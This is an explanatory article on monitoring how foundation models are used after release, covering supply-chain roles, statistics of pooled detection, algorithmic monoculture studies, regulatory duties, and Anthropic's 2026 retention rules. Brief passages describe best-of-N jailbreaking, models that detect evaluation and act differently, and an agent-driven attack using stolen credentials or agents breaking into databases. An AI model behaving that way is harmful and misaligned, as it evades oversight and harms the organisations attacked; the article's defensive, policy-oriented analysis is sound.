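# Monitoring the downstream use of foundation models to find and fix large-scale problems

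## Foundation models, the businesses that build on them, and what monitoring means

Downstream monitoring of a foundation model means collecting and analysing information about how people use the model after its release, and with what effects, and then acting on that information. Researchers and regulators are debating whether the company that builds a model should be required to do this, or should at least have an incentive to. The purpose is to find and correct problems that are too thinly spread for any one business using the model to notice.

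Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The term in EU law is "general-purpose AI model". One of their examples was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which users could adapt to a new task by describing it in words. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and others have to build on it. Sharing a model saves a great deal of effort, since an improvement to it benefits every product built on it, but its flaws also spread to those products.

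### One request and the parties behind it

Several organisations can be involved in producing one chatbot answer, as in the customer-service example in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026). Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot whether she can return headphones she has already opened. She is the end user. The shop is the deployer, because it has built the model into its own service. Its software combines her question with instructions on how to answer, the returns policy and perhaps her order history, and sends it all to the host, the company whose servers run the model. The provider is the company that developed the model, and it may also be the host. The host's servers send a reply to the shop, whose software may screen it for forbidden content before the customer reads it.

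Such an exchange also affects people who take no part in it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls them recipients, and Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, call them affected people. For example, a recruiter may reject a job applicant based on a recommendation from a model the applicant has never used.

One company often fills several roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives examples of how companies filled these roles at the time. OpenAI was the provider, host and deployer of ChatGPT. Mistral provided Mistral Large, which Microsoft hosted. Duolingo, a language-learning company, deployed Duolingo Max, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the same overlap of roles.

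Deployers also differ in how much they change the model. Some only write instructions for it, while others fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own data. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that such changes can weaken the provider's safety features, intentionally or accidentally. EU law splits deployers in this broad sense into "downstream providers", which integrate a model into an AI system, and "deployers" in a narrower sense, which use such a system in their own work.

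Information about how the model is used is split among these companies, as the work is. The shop can find out whether the customer got her refund, but it knows little about how the model works internally. The host processes the text of the question and answer, but under a zero-data-retention contract nobody stores it afterwards. The provider may see very little if another company hosts the model, and even less if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that there is then no central point from which to observe the model's use.

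### Monitoring compared with testing before release

Researchers don't yet agree on what counts as monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers to write *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They define monitoring as any measurement, continuous or occasional, of a system that is at least partly in operation. To keep their task manageable, they left out measures of the surrounding society, such as adoption rates and economic trends, which Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop include. The wider scope is more useful for large-scale problems, because some effects may appear only in surveys or employment figures, not in a system's logs.

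Before release, and before anyone is harmed, a provider can test a model under controlled conditions with prepared questions and simulated attacks, and can compare two models on the same questions. But the results may not hold outside the test. Rao and colleagues observe that the same input can produce different outputs, that real use varies in more ways than a test can, and that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. Stein and Dunlop add that a model's performance may also change once a deployer connects it to a web browser or another tool, and test questions cannot assess harm to a society.

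Monitoring takes place under real conditions, which analysts cannot control. They also often lack a correct answer to compare an output with, because in live use such answers tend to arrive late, cost a lot or not exist. Testing and monitoring are therefore both needed, and analysts can use what they find through monitoring to design the next round of tests.

### Three kinds of information

Stein and colleagues sort information about a model in use into three kinds. For each kind, they suggest who usually holds the information and what hinders sharing it.

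| Kind of information | Example | Usual source | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and model use: who uses the model, in which sectors and places | Volume of requests by industry | Hosts | Competitors could learn where the market has gaps |
| Application use: what people do with the finished product | Purpose of a request, such as CV screening or therapy | Deployers | Companies may regard the figures as commercially sensitive |
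| Impacts and incidents: what follows for people and society | Reports of harm, refused requests, closed accounts | Mostly observation from outside | Details of misuse can help attackers |

Each of the three kinds of information is of little use alone. In recruitment, for example, request volumes could show that many firms depend on one model, and logs from the firms' own products could show whether they use it to draft job adverts or to rank applicants. Only a study of outcomes would show whether applicants with certain names fare worse. With all three, a regulator could estimate how many people the bias affects and work out who can remove it. The word "interconnected" in the paper's title refers to combining the information in this way, which is harder than collecting any one kind because different companies hold it and have commercial reasons not to share it.

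### Four types of large-scale problem

A large-scale problem is a harm that matters because it recurs across many users or deployers, or because one coordinated operation reaches many victims. Ordinary incident reporting works poorly for such harms. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how an incident database could record a harm that is spread over thousands of people and cannot be observed in any single case.

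The simplest type is a defect repeated across many products. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in an update to one of OpenAI's GPT models, which can pass down to countless products. Suppose a new version of a model occasionally misreads a decimal comma, so that 2,5 becomes 25. The error appears in an invoicing tool, a recipe app and a pharmacy's chatbot. If it occurs once in 50,000 conversations, a deployer with 10,000 conversations a month will see it about once every five months and may well dismiss it as a one-off. Two thousand deployers of that size will together see it about 400 times a month.

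Coordinated misuse is deliberate, so the people behind it have reason to make each step look ordinary. A fraud ring might request a friendly opening message from one account and a translation of it from another. Neither request would look suspicious on its own. Some companies already scan conversations to find state-backed hackers and close their accounts, according to Stein and Dunlop.

A model can slowly affect a population without any error or bad intent. Language models sometimes agree with whatever the user already believes, which researchers call sycophancy. If heavy users of such a model became surer of their opinions over a year and consulted other people less, each transcript would still look pleasant and unremarkable. Detecting the change would take expensive repeated measurements over a long period and a comparison with people who do not use the model.

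The remaining type is a failure that many institutions share because they rely on the same model. Such failures do harm by removing people's alternatives. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can normally try another, but if most employers screen CVs with one model, the same mistake may lead all of them to reject her. Stein and colleagues raise this possibility, and they also propose counting hosts' downtime, since an outage at one host would stop every service that depends on it. A deployer could examine its own product carefully and still not know that its competitors' products have the same weakness.

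### The rules that providers set for use

An acceptable use policy is a provider's statement of what people may and may not do with its model. It binds deployers and end users because the provider writes it into its terms of service or licence. If they breach it, the provider can limit the number of requests they make or close their account. A separate set of rules, the model behaviour policy, governs what the model will produce.

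*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers. Bans on fraud, harassment and malware were common, but other restrictions varied. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited political campaigning while Google and Meta did not, and eight of the 30 developers ruled out uses such as legal, medical or financial advice. Developers disclosed much less about enforcement. Of ten leading developers in a 2023 survey that Klyman cites, three disclosed how they enforced their policy and two gave users any justification when they enforced it. It was often unclear whether a cloud company hosting another developer's model had to enforce that developer's policy, and a private contract could permit a use that the public policy forbade.

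A policy gives analysts a working definition of misuse to monitor for. It can also point them at the wrong people, such as someone in distress who mentions self-harm to a chatbot and triggers a rule meant for others. The larger limitation is that some problems break no policy, including a misread decimal comma, sycophancy, and a whole industry's dependence on one model. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya, 2025) found that providers of restricted-access models monitor for policy violations, a practice generally called abuse monitoring. A provider that monitors for nothing else is looking mainly for misuse, one of the four types of problem.

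### The monitoring cycle

Information on use helps only if someone acts on it. The full cycle has six steps: observe, detect, diagnose, correct, check and report. In the case of the decimal comma, the provider observes by keeping records of use and gathering complaints from deployers. It detects the problem when complaints about wrong amounts rise above their usual level. Diagnosis means finding the cause, which could be the model, a deployer's instructions or the way the host runs the model. The cause determines which company has to make the repair. If the fault is in the model, the provider can correct it by retraining, withdrawing the new version or adding a filter. It then checks the repair by measuring the error rate again and looking for faults the repair has introduced. Finally, it reports what went wrong and what it changed to deployers and, if the problem is serious enough, to regulators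 and the public.

One step does not automatically lead to the next. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues said it was often unclear what the plan was once somebody had found an anomaly. Experience in hospitals suggests that this gap matters. Incident reporting there works best when it leads to standardised corrective actions, according to studies cited by Stein and colleagues. Different organisations may also be responsible for different steps. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says that the product's developer should track drift (a gradual change in how a system performs), that the hospital or practice that adopts the product should monitor clinical safety, and that the findings of both should shape the next version. This may not happen if each organisation keeps its data to itself.

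Outsiders have more evidence about reporting than about any other step, and it shows that disclosure is poor. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, and use and impact after release were among the most opaque subjects. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers had since changed both the indicators and the set of companies. In the 2024 edition, companies scored just 15% on downstream impact, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, still describes progress as uneven.

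A low disclosure score does not prove that a company fails to monitor. Pratt and Tanjaya concluded that providers collect some information on impacts but generally don't share it. *Silent Updates* (2026) stresses, however, that deployers and regulators can act only on what is visible from outside. If a provider repairs a model without announcing it, a deployer sees only another unexplained change in its product.

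### Duties and incentives

A provider may monitor because it has a legal duty to or because it has an incentive to. Under a duty, a law or regulator orders the provider to monitor and can penalise it for failing to, even if no one has been harmed. An incentive leaves the choice to the provider but changes what it gains or loses by monitoring. One option Williams and colleagues discuss is clarifying how tort law (the law of compensation for harm) applies to companies that modify models. This would create an incentive to monitor, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to find faults early. But the company also has a reason to avoid creating records that show it knew of a fault, so the net effect of liability on monitoring is hard to predict.

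The UK's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, an arrangement that Stein and colleagues present as a model for voluntary cooperation on AI. It can also compel businesses to answer its surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017. Voluntary arrangements are more flexible, but the companies that choose to cooperate may not be typical. Compulsory data collection can include nearly all companies, as long as the government knows what to ask for.

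A duty can also apply to a single step of the cycle, as the EU's requirement to report serious incidents does, and it may then work against the other steps. Stein and colleagues give the example of a company that has to publish how much misuse it finds. Searching harder will make the company look worse, so it has a reason to search less.

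## The case for making the provider watch downstream use

The argument for legally requiring providers to monitor downstream use has five premises. Providers cannot foresee every use when they test a model before release. Some harms become visible only when someone combines cases from many deployers. The provider or host can see those cases together. A correction at that level reaches every product built on the model. Without a duty, providers will invest too little in monitoring, because other people bear much of the harm. Each premise holds only within limits, and those limits affect what duty would make sense and who else should have one.

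### What testers cannot know in advance

People also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, so earlier tests can understate its abilities. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024), a response to draft US guidelines, calls this shortfall an "elicitation gap". For example, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to work through a problem in written steps, considerably improved models' reasoning without changing the models. The response also cites a study in which reformatting a prompt moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. It recommends treating a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

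A deployer that writes better instructions than the testers did may therefore sell a more capable product than anyone tested, and one that formats its requests badly may sell a less capable one. Stein and Dunlop add that nobody can anticipate the consequences of two AI systems interacting. This premise is the least disputed of the five. Rao and colleagues describe agreement across the field that monitoring after release is necessary. However, the premise does not establish that the provider should do the monitoring.

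### What one deployer sees and what the pool holds

Take again 2,000 deployers with 10,000 conversations each a month, and suppose that a defect occurs in 1 of every 20,000 conversations. Each deployer then expects half a case a month. If the cases are independent, the number that a deployer sees follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The chance of seeing k cases when λ are expected is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, which for λ = 0.5 gives these results:

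| Cases in a month | Share of deployers | Number of deployers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 1,213 |
| One | 30.3% | 607 |
| Two or more | 9.0% | 180 |

In a month, about nine in ten deployers see at most one case of the problem, and those who see one cannot tell whether it is a one-off. The pooled records of all 2,000 deployers contain about 1,000 cases. A single deployer would need 20 months to collect the ten examples needed for a diagnosis, while pooled records would provide ten in about seven hours.

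Pooling also makes a defect easier to distinguish from unrelated problems. Suppose each deployer normally receives five complaints a month about other matters. That number typically fluctuates by about 2.2, its square root, so a deployer wouldn't notice an average increase of half a complaint. Across all 2,000 deployers, the usual total is 10,000 and typically fluctuates by 100, so the defect's extra 1,000 complaints are ten times the typical fluctuation. In general, pooling n similar deployers multiplies the signal by n but the noise only by the square root of n.

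The example assumes that the defect is spread evenly and that somebody recognises each case. If all 1,000 cases occurred at 100 pharmacies, each pharmacy would see ten a month and could find the defect without the provider's help. And 1,000 faulty conversations among 20 million are hard to find unless users complain or the analysts know what to look for.

### Where the data meet and where a repair starts

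Someone has to hold the pooled data, and the host already handles the deployers' traffic. Stein and colleagues point out that the host may analyse these data anonymously even though its customers expect privacy. According to Stanford HAI, developers that monitor their distribution channels are "best positioned to understand how models are used in practice". But a provider whose model runs on another company's servers depends on deployers to monitor use and pass the information on, as Rao and colleagues note from the 2024 transparency index. A duty to monitor therefore suits a provider that is also the host. For other providers, the law would have to put the duty on the host or require contracts that give the provider the data. Privacy promises to customers further limit what can be monitored.

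Repairing models is usually compared to repairing cars. *Three Ideas for Regulating Generative AI*, a summary of comments that a Stanford-Princeton team submitted to the US government, describes how the road safety regulator monitors the supply chain and recalls cars when a batch of brakes is faulty. The team wanted the government to arrange similar tracking of the models and datasets behind each AI product. A hosted model is easier to repair than a brake because the host can change the copy on its own servers without customers bringing anything in.

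However, a deployer that runs its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't get the repair until it installs the new version, and one that has fine-tuned the old version may have to fine-tune the new one too. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a provider could predict or mitigate the risks of every modification. Where a provider can repair a model centrally, a faulty repair spreads as quickly as a good one.

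### Why providers would do too little

A provider can harm others by acting sensibly in its own interest, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that each of the 1,000 monthly cases costs an end user €20, for a total of €20,000 a month. Monitoring to find the defect would cost the provider €5,000 a month, but the defect costs it only €2,000 a month in lost contracts. The provider would therefore lose €3,000 a month by monitoring, even though society would gain €15,000. Economists call damage that falls on outsiders an externality, and it is a standard reason for regulation.

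Practitioners in the workshops of Rao and colleagues said that companies had no incentive to build monitoring unless customers would pay for it as an extra feature, and that AI makers and deployers had too little reason to worry about harm to people. Pratt and Tanjaya list misaligned incentives among the main obstacles to collecting and sharing information on impacts. This testimony doesn't measure how far monitoring falls short. Providers already look for violations of their policies, and they lose business when a fault annoys paying customers. The shortfall is probably largest where the injured person is not a customer, like a job applicant whom a recruiter's software rejects. The argument also depends on what monitoring costs. If it cost €30,000 a month in the example, the provider would be right not to do it.

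### Do different deployers inherit the same failures?

Requiring providers to monitor downstream use would achieve little if each deployer's product failed in its own way. Deployers that use the same model unaltered share its faults. It is less clear whether they still share faults when they adapt the model or choose different ones. Researchers study this question under the name "algorithmic monoculture", which means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of a group's decisions even if it is more accurate for each member alone.

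In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the systems failed independently, so a result above 1 means excess overlap. In one set of experiments, they trained simple models for several tasks on credit records or US census data. Some groups of models learned from the same examples, and others from different examples from the same source. Failures generally overlapped more in the groups that shared examples, but error rates were nearly identical, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

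Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. The researchers used CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. To their surprise, the failures of models trained from scratch overlapped more than those of models built on CLIP. For both images and text, failures overlapped more when the researchers trained only a small classifier on the foundation model's output than when they fine-tuned the whole model. If this carries over to today's much larger models, deployers that only write instructions for a model will share more faults than those that retrain it.

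*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared nine commercial systems, three each for recognising facial emotions, spoken commands and the sentiment of a text. On all eleven datasets, the three systems failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken commands, for example, their error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. Multiplying these gives an expected 2.7% of recordings that all three would get wrong, but all three got 12.9% wrong.

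Later versions did little to fix the errors that all three systems shared. When one system improved, these cases accounted for only 10% of the improvement on average, although they had made up 27% of its earlier errors. A provider that measures only its own error rate cannot tell which of its errors leave people with no alternative.

Language models show a similar overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Having the same developer raised agreement by two to seven percentage points. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often when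 wrong, even if they came from different companies.

The same researchers simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants for one job description. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

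Computer code is another example. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent programs.

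The best field evidence comes from hiring, though not from a foundation model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One company, pymetrics, had screened them all by scoring how applicants played online games. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with the 3% expected by chance in a rough calculation from the average rejection rate of 42%. Of those who applied for ten, 4% received none, which is also more than chance would produce. The paper also reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, which probably had little screening software in common. Rejections in that experiment overlapped no more than chance predicts. A single employer could not have found the pattern in the pymetrics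 data, because it does not know how its applicants fared elsewhere.

The same study shows that pooling data can hide gaps between groups. In the US, a hiring process invites scrutiny if one group's selection rate is significantly below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Researchers from pymetrics had found no such gap between racial groups across all applications. Bommasani and colleagues also found none, but when they examined each position separately, 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions had received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. A provider must therefore be able to break its data down by deployer and by affected group, but it often cannot. In this study, for example, about 60% of the applicants had not stated their race.

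Some researchers question how much such overlaps mean. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear, depending on how analysts define independence and which models and questions they include. If some questions are hard for every model, models can get the same ones wrong without a shared cause. Toups and colleagues had considered this objection and replied that difficulty depends on who is answering, since people had no trouble with the sample of images that all three systems got wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), by Hedden and Raghavan, doubts that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. Raghavan had co-written the critical paper of 2021, but he and Hedden conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose.

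For a monitoring duty, it matters more that products make the same errors than why they do. An error that 2,000 products make is worth finding even if they make it because the question was hard. However, the studies weaken the idea that one provider's data would be enough, since models from competing companies often fail on the same cases.

### Deployers, governments and independent researchers

Deployers know things that a provider cannot learn from its logs. A pharmacist sees at once that 25 tablets is the wrong dose, but to the provider it is just a plausible number. Rao and colleagues found that useful measures differ so much between uses that standard monitoring tools are hard to build, and one of their participants observed that the stakes depend on who is using a system, for instance children or doctors. *Three Ideas for Regulating Generative AI* argues that a foundation model is not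 itself a product; consumers use the products built on it. For products built on open models, it argues that regulators in finance, medicine and law should enforce their existing rules on the companies that sell them. Responsibility would then lie with the business that chose the use, profits from it and knows the people it affects.

This argument is convincing for a fault in one product but much less so for a rare fault in many. In the pooling example, 1,820 of the 2,000 deployers would see no more than one case a month, however well they understood their customers. Most could not repair the model either. A reporting channel would combine the deployers' knowledge with the provider's overview. Even if deployers passed on only one case in twenty, the provider would receive 50 reports of the same error each month.

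Stein and colleagues want governments to take the lead. They argue that companies have little incentive to share what they find, that industry-funded monitoring can be of poor quality, and that outside researchers rarely get the data they need. A government can require companies to report, receive the reports as a neutral party and make sure someone acts on them, as medicines regulators already do. It could also combine data from competing providers, which is very useful if their models share errors. Pratt and Tanjaya also recommend that policymakers plan national monitoring functions.

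But a government can lead without reading conversations. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. They would have governments set standards, require monitoring and secure access for outside assessors, while companies develop the measurements and share the results. Expertise is also scarce in government, and Rao and colleagues cite an assessment that many US federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms. This kind of government leadership relies on a provider duty, because the state would order and check work that the provider carries out.

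Independent researchers have no product to protect. In the pymetrics case, outsiders thought to look at each position, while the company's researchers looked at the overall figures. They could publish what they found because their agreement with the company didn't let it edit or veto the research. Stanford HAI argues that outside evaluation provides more accountability than letting others reproduce a company's own tests, because outsiders can decide what to look for.

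Outside researchers usually need the company's consent to get access, and this takes time. The pymetrics data ended in December 2022 and the results appeared in June 2026, so a faulty model could have screened applicants for several more years before anyone read the findings. Such research can show what a provider has overlooked, but it cannot replace daily monitoring. Some useful work doesn't require consent. Kim and colleagues used public leaderboard data for most of their study, and they urge the people who run leaderboards to track correlated errors continuously.

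The best choice of monitor thus depends on the problem. The following division of duties is one that fits the evidence:

| Problem | Best placed to detect it | Best placed to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Defect repeated across products | Provider or host, with reports from deployers | Provider |
| Coordinated misuse | Host, by comparing accounts | Host or provider |
| Slow effect on a population | Independent researchers, with surveys and usage data | Provider, if the model is the cause |
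| Failure shared by many institutions | Government, or researchers with data from several providers | Deployers and their regulators |

Requiring providers to monitor downstream use can address repeated defects and much coordinated misuse. For slow effects and shared failures, the provider would mainly contribute data. When duties are divided, each party may assume that another is watching, so the law has to name who acts on a finding. For the related problem of modified models, Williams and colleagues recommend that legislators move cautiously, starting with requirements on the original developers, monitoring the companies that modify the models, and then adding targeted duties for those that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

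### Power over lawful uses

A monitoring duty would also have a handful of companies watching how businesses, journalists and campaigners use a general-purpose tool, and those companies could cut off any of these users. Some providers already forbid lawful activities such as political campaigning, and a duty could make them stricter. If the law punishes providers for harm they miss but not for lawful uses they block, blocking is safer for them. Williams and colleagues warn that rules for the original developers may make those developers overly restrictive. Rao and colleagues note that developers disclose little about appeals, so people whose accounts a provider closes may have little recourse.

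A company that hosts a model and also sells its own chatbot competes with some of its customers, and monitoring their traffic could show it which products are succeeding. The cost of monitoring may also favour large providers, because they can spread it over more customers. *Three Ideas for Regulating Generative AI* similarly opposed licences for AI development because they could leave the field to a few developers.

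Providers already have much of this power, because they enforce their policies without any duty to monitor. A law could add conditions that voluntary monitoring lacks: reasons for each closure, a right of appeal, a ban on using the data to compete with customers, and outside checks on how many lawful users the provider blocks. It could also cover fewer businesses. Stein and Dunlop mention arguments for restricting usage monitoring to those that deploy autonomous agents or operate in high-risk industries.

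A duty to find and repair defects is much easier to defend against this objection than a duty to police users. To deal with a misread decimal comma, the provider has to count errors and repair the model, which requires no power over anyone's account. But it has to identify and close accounts to stop a fraud ring, and some of them will belong to innocent people. Legislators who want both duties would do better to write them separately and attach the safeguards for users to the policing duty.

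## What a provider can and cannot see

Pooled records make rare defects much easier to find, but only for a company that holds them. Whether the provider holds them depends mainly on how customers access its model.

### Six ways to reach a model

A provider sees the most in its own app. When people use ChatGPT or Claude directly, the company stores their conversations under their accounts and can track one user's activity from week to week.

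The second route is the application programming interface (API), through which a deployer's software sends requests to the model. The provider receives the text and knows which deployer is paying, but it normally doesn't know who typed the question. It also deletes most of the text after a while. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists 30 days for the standard retention setting and different periods for some features. Requests that deployers submit in bulk for later processing stay for 29 days, and uploaded files can stay until the deployer deletes them.

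A cloud company may also resell the model. What the provider can see then depends on the details of the contract, and can differ greatly even between deployers that buy the same model from the same company. Amazon, for example, sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes the data as it does for its own API. It also sells Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon processes the data and stored conversations stay in Amazon's environment. Google Cloud likewise offers one version that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages.

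Customers can add zero data retention to the API or cloud routes. Even under the older form, which Anthropic now calls "legacy", software can check each request as it passes through. The arrangement doesn't cover consumer plans, bulk processing, uploaded files, flagged content or anything the company must keep for legal reasons.

Some providers let customers run a closed model on their own servers. Google has offered its Gemini models this way since 2025, including on machines with no internet connection. The provider knows who bought the model, but learns only what the customer chooses or has agreed to report about how it is used. When a model's weights are available to download, the provider may not even know who has a copy.

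| Route | Who holds prompts and outputs | Who knows the user | Who can learn of real-world effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Provider | Provider, through the account | The user; the provider if someone complains |
| API | Provider for a limited time; deployer if it keeps them | Provider knows the deployer; deployer may know the end user | Mainly the deployer |
| Resale through a cloud company | Cloud company or provider, depending on who manages the service | Cloud company knows the deployer; deployer may know the end user | Mainly the deployer |
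| Zero data retention | Deployer, if anyone, apart from exceptions such as flagged content | As for the API or cloud service | Mainly the deployer |
| Customer's own servers | Customer | Customer; provider knows only the buyer | Customer |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, if anyone | Scattered; no one has an overview |

### What complete logs leave out

Even a provider that stored everything would see only what passes through its servers. When the online shop's customer asks about her opened headphones, the provider sees a request from the shop's account. OpenAI and Anthropic both let deployers attach a coded identifier for each end user, so that the provider can tell that one person sent forty suspicious requests without learning that person's name. But each deployer makes up its own codes. If a fraudster uses the shop's chatbot on Monday and a bank's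 chatbot on Tuesday, the provider sees requests from two businesses and can't tell from the codes that they came from the same person.

The log also ends with the output. Suppose the decimal-comma error produces 1,000 wrong invoices. A bookkeeper may correct 950 of them before they go out, while the other 50 customers pay ten times too much. All 1,000 records look alike to the provider. It sees somewhat more when the model works as an agent, because the results of the model's commands usually come back to it as text. Even then, the log may show that an agent deleted a database but not whether the business had a backup.

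A rejected job applicant may appear in the log only as a name on a CV, with no sign of whether the recruiter followed the model's advice. To find out, the provider would need reports from deployers, complaints from the people affected or a study of outcomes, none of which it would get by storing conversations for longer.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Storage matters for finding misuse spread over many requests, and it became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. Anthropic required all prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform, even for customers that had zero data retention for earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applies to models that the company designates because they are substantially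 more capable and would be riskier if misused. Terms for its other models did not change.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why checking requests one at a time isn't enough. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. Espionage and data extortion can also consist of many steps that look harmless separately. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, mentions an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

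The company also blocks employees from reading the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled procedure, for instance after software has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The company automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless the software has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. These exceptions worried some users. A commenter in lebovic's thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* pointed out that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only "in almost all cases", and that for programmers who work with an agent, "all traffic" amounts to nearly their whole codebase.

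Large customers had more practical objections. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that a regulated firm that let Anthropic store its data had to notify its own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Many firms understood the security argument but still could not use the models. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* links to a report that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the rule. The terms also affected companies that had no contract with Anthropic. In the forum post *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models*, a user of Cursor, a programming tool that offers Claude, writes that Cursor made its customers' administrators accept the storage terms before they could enable Fable.

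Anthropic had expected the resistance. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, but predicted that it would be unpopular and said it could hurt the business, "especially if competitors do not follow". About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most advanced models.

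This is unusually direct evidence for the claim that providers have too little incentive to monitor. A company that monitors more than its rivals can lose customers, and a legal duty on all providers would remove that disadvantage. However, competition also pushed both companies to look for ways to monitor that expose less customer data. A law that simply required 30 days' storage might have discouraged that search.

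On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores conversations in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers contributed to the design, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Help Net Security points out that these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their views may not represent the market.

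Anthropic's documentation still requires 30 days of data storage for six models, but eligible customers can now hold the data themselves. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change. Until the new system was ready, the company gave these customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. For some weeks, some of them could therefore use the models without the storage that Anthropic had called essential in August.

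### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

The system entered public beta on 23 November. Anthropic's software screens each customer request individually, as it did under the older zero-retention terms. The prompt and the answer then go to storage that the customer controls, such as Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The customer encrypts the data with its own keys, decides who may open the data and records who does.

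Automated systems then analyse the most recent part of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs that someone is using stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. A stolen access key is hard to detect without analysing requests together, because each one can look ordinary by itself.

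If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer can collect the alert from storage or feed it into its existing security software. According to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the customer's security team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, so no Anthropic employee has to read them. Many customers had asked for this because rules restrict who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have the necessary clearance.

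Anthropic does not charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data, and they need staff to handle the alerts. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so an outsider who knows only that a company uses the system cannot tell who can read that company's conversations.

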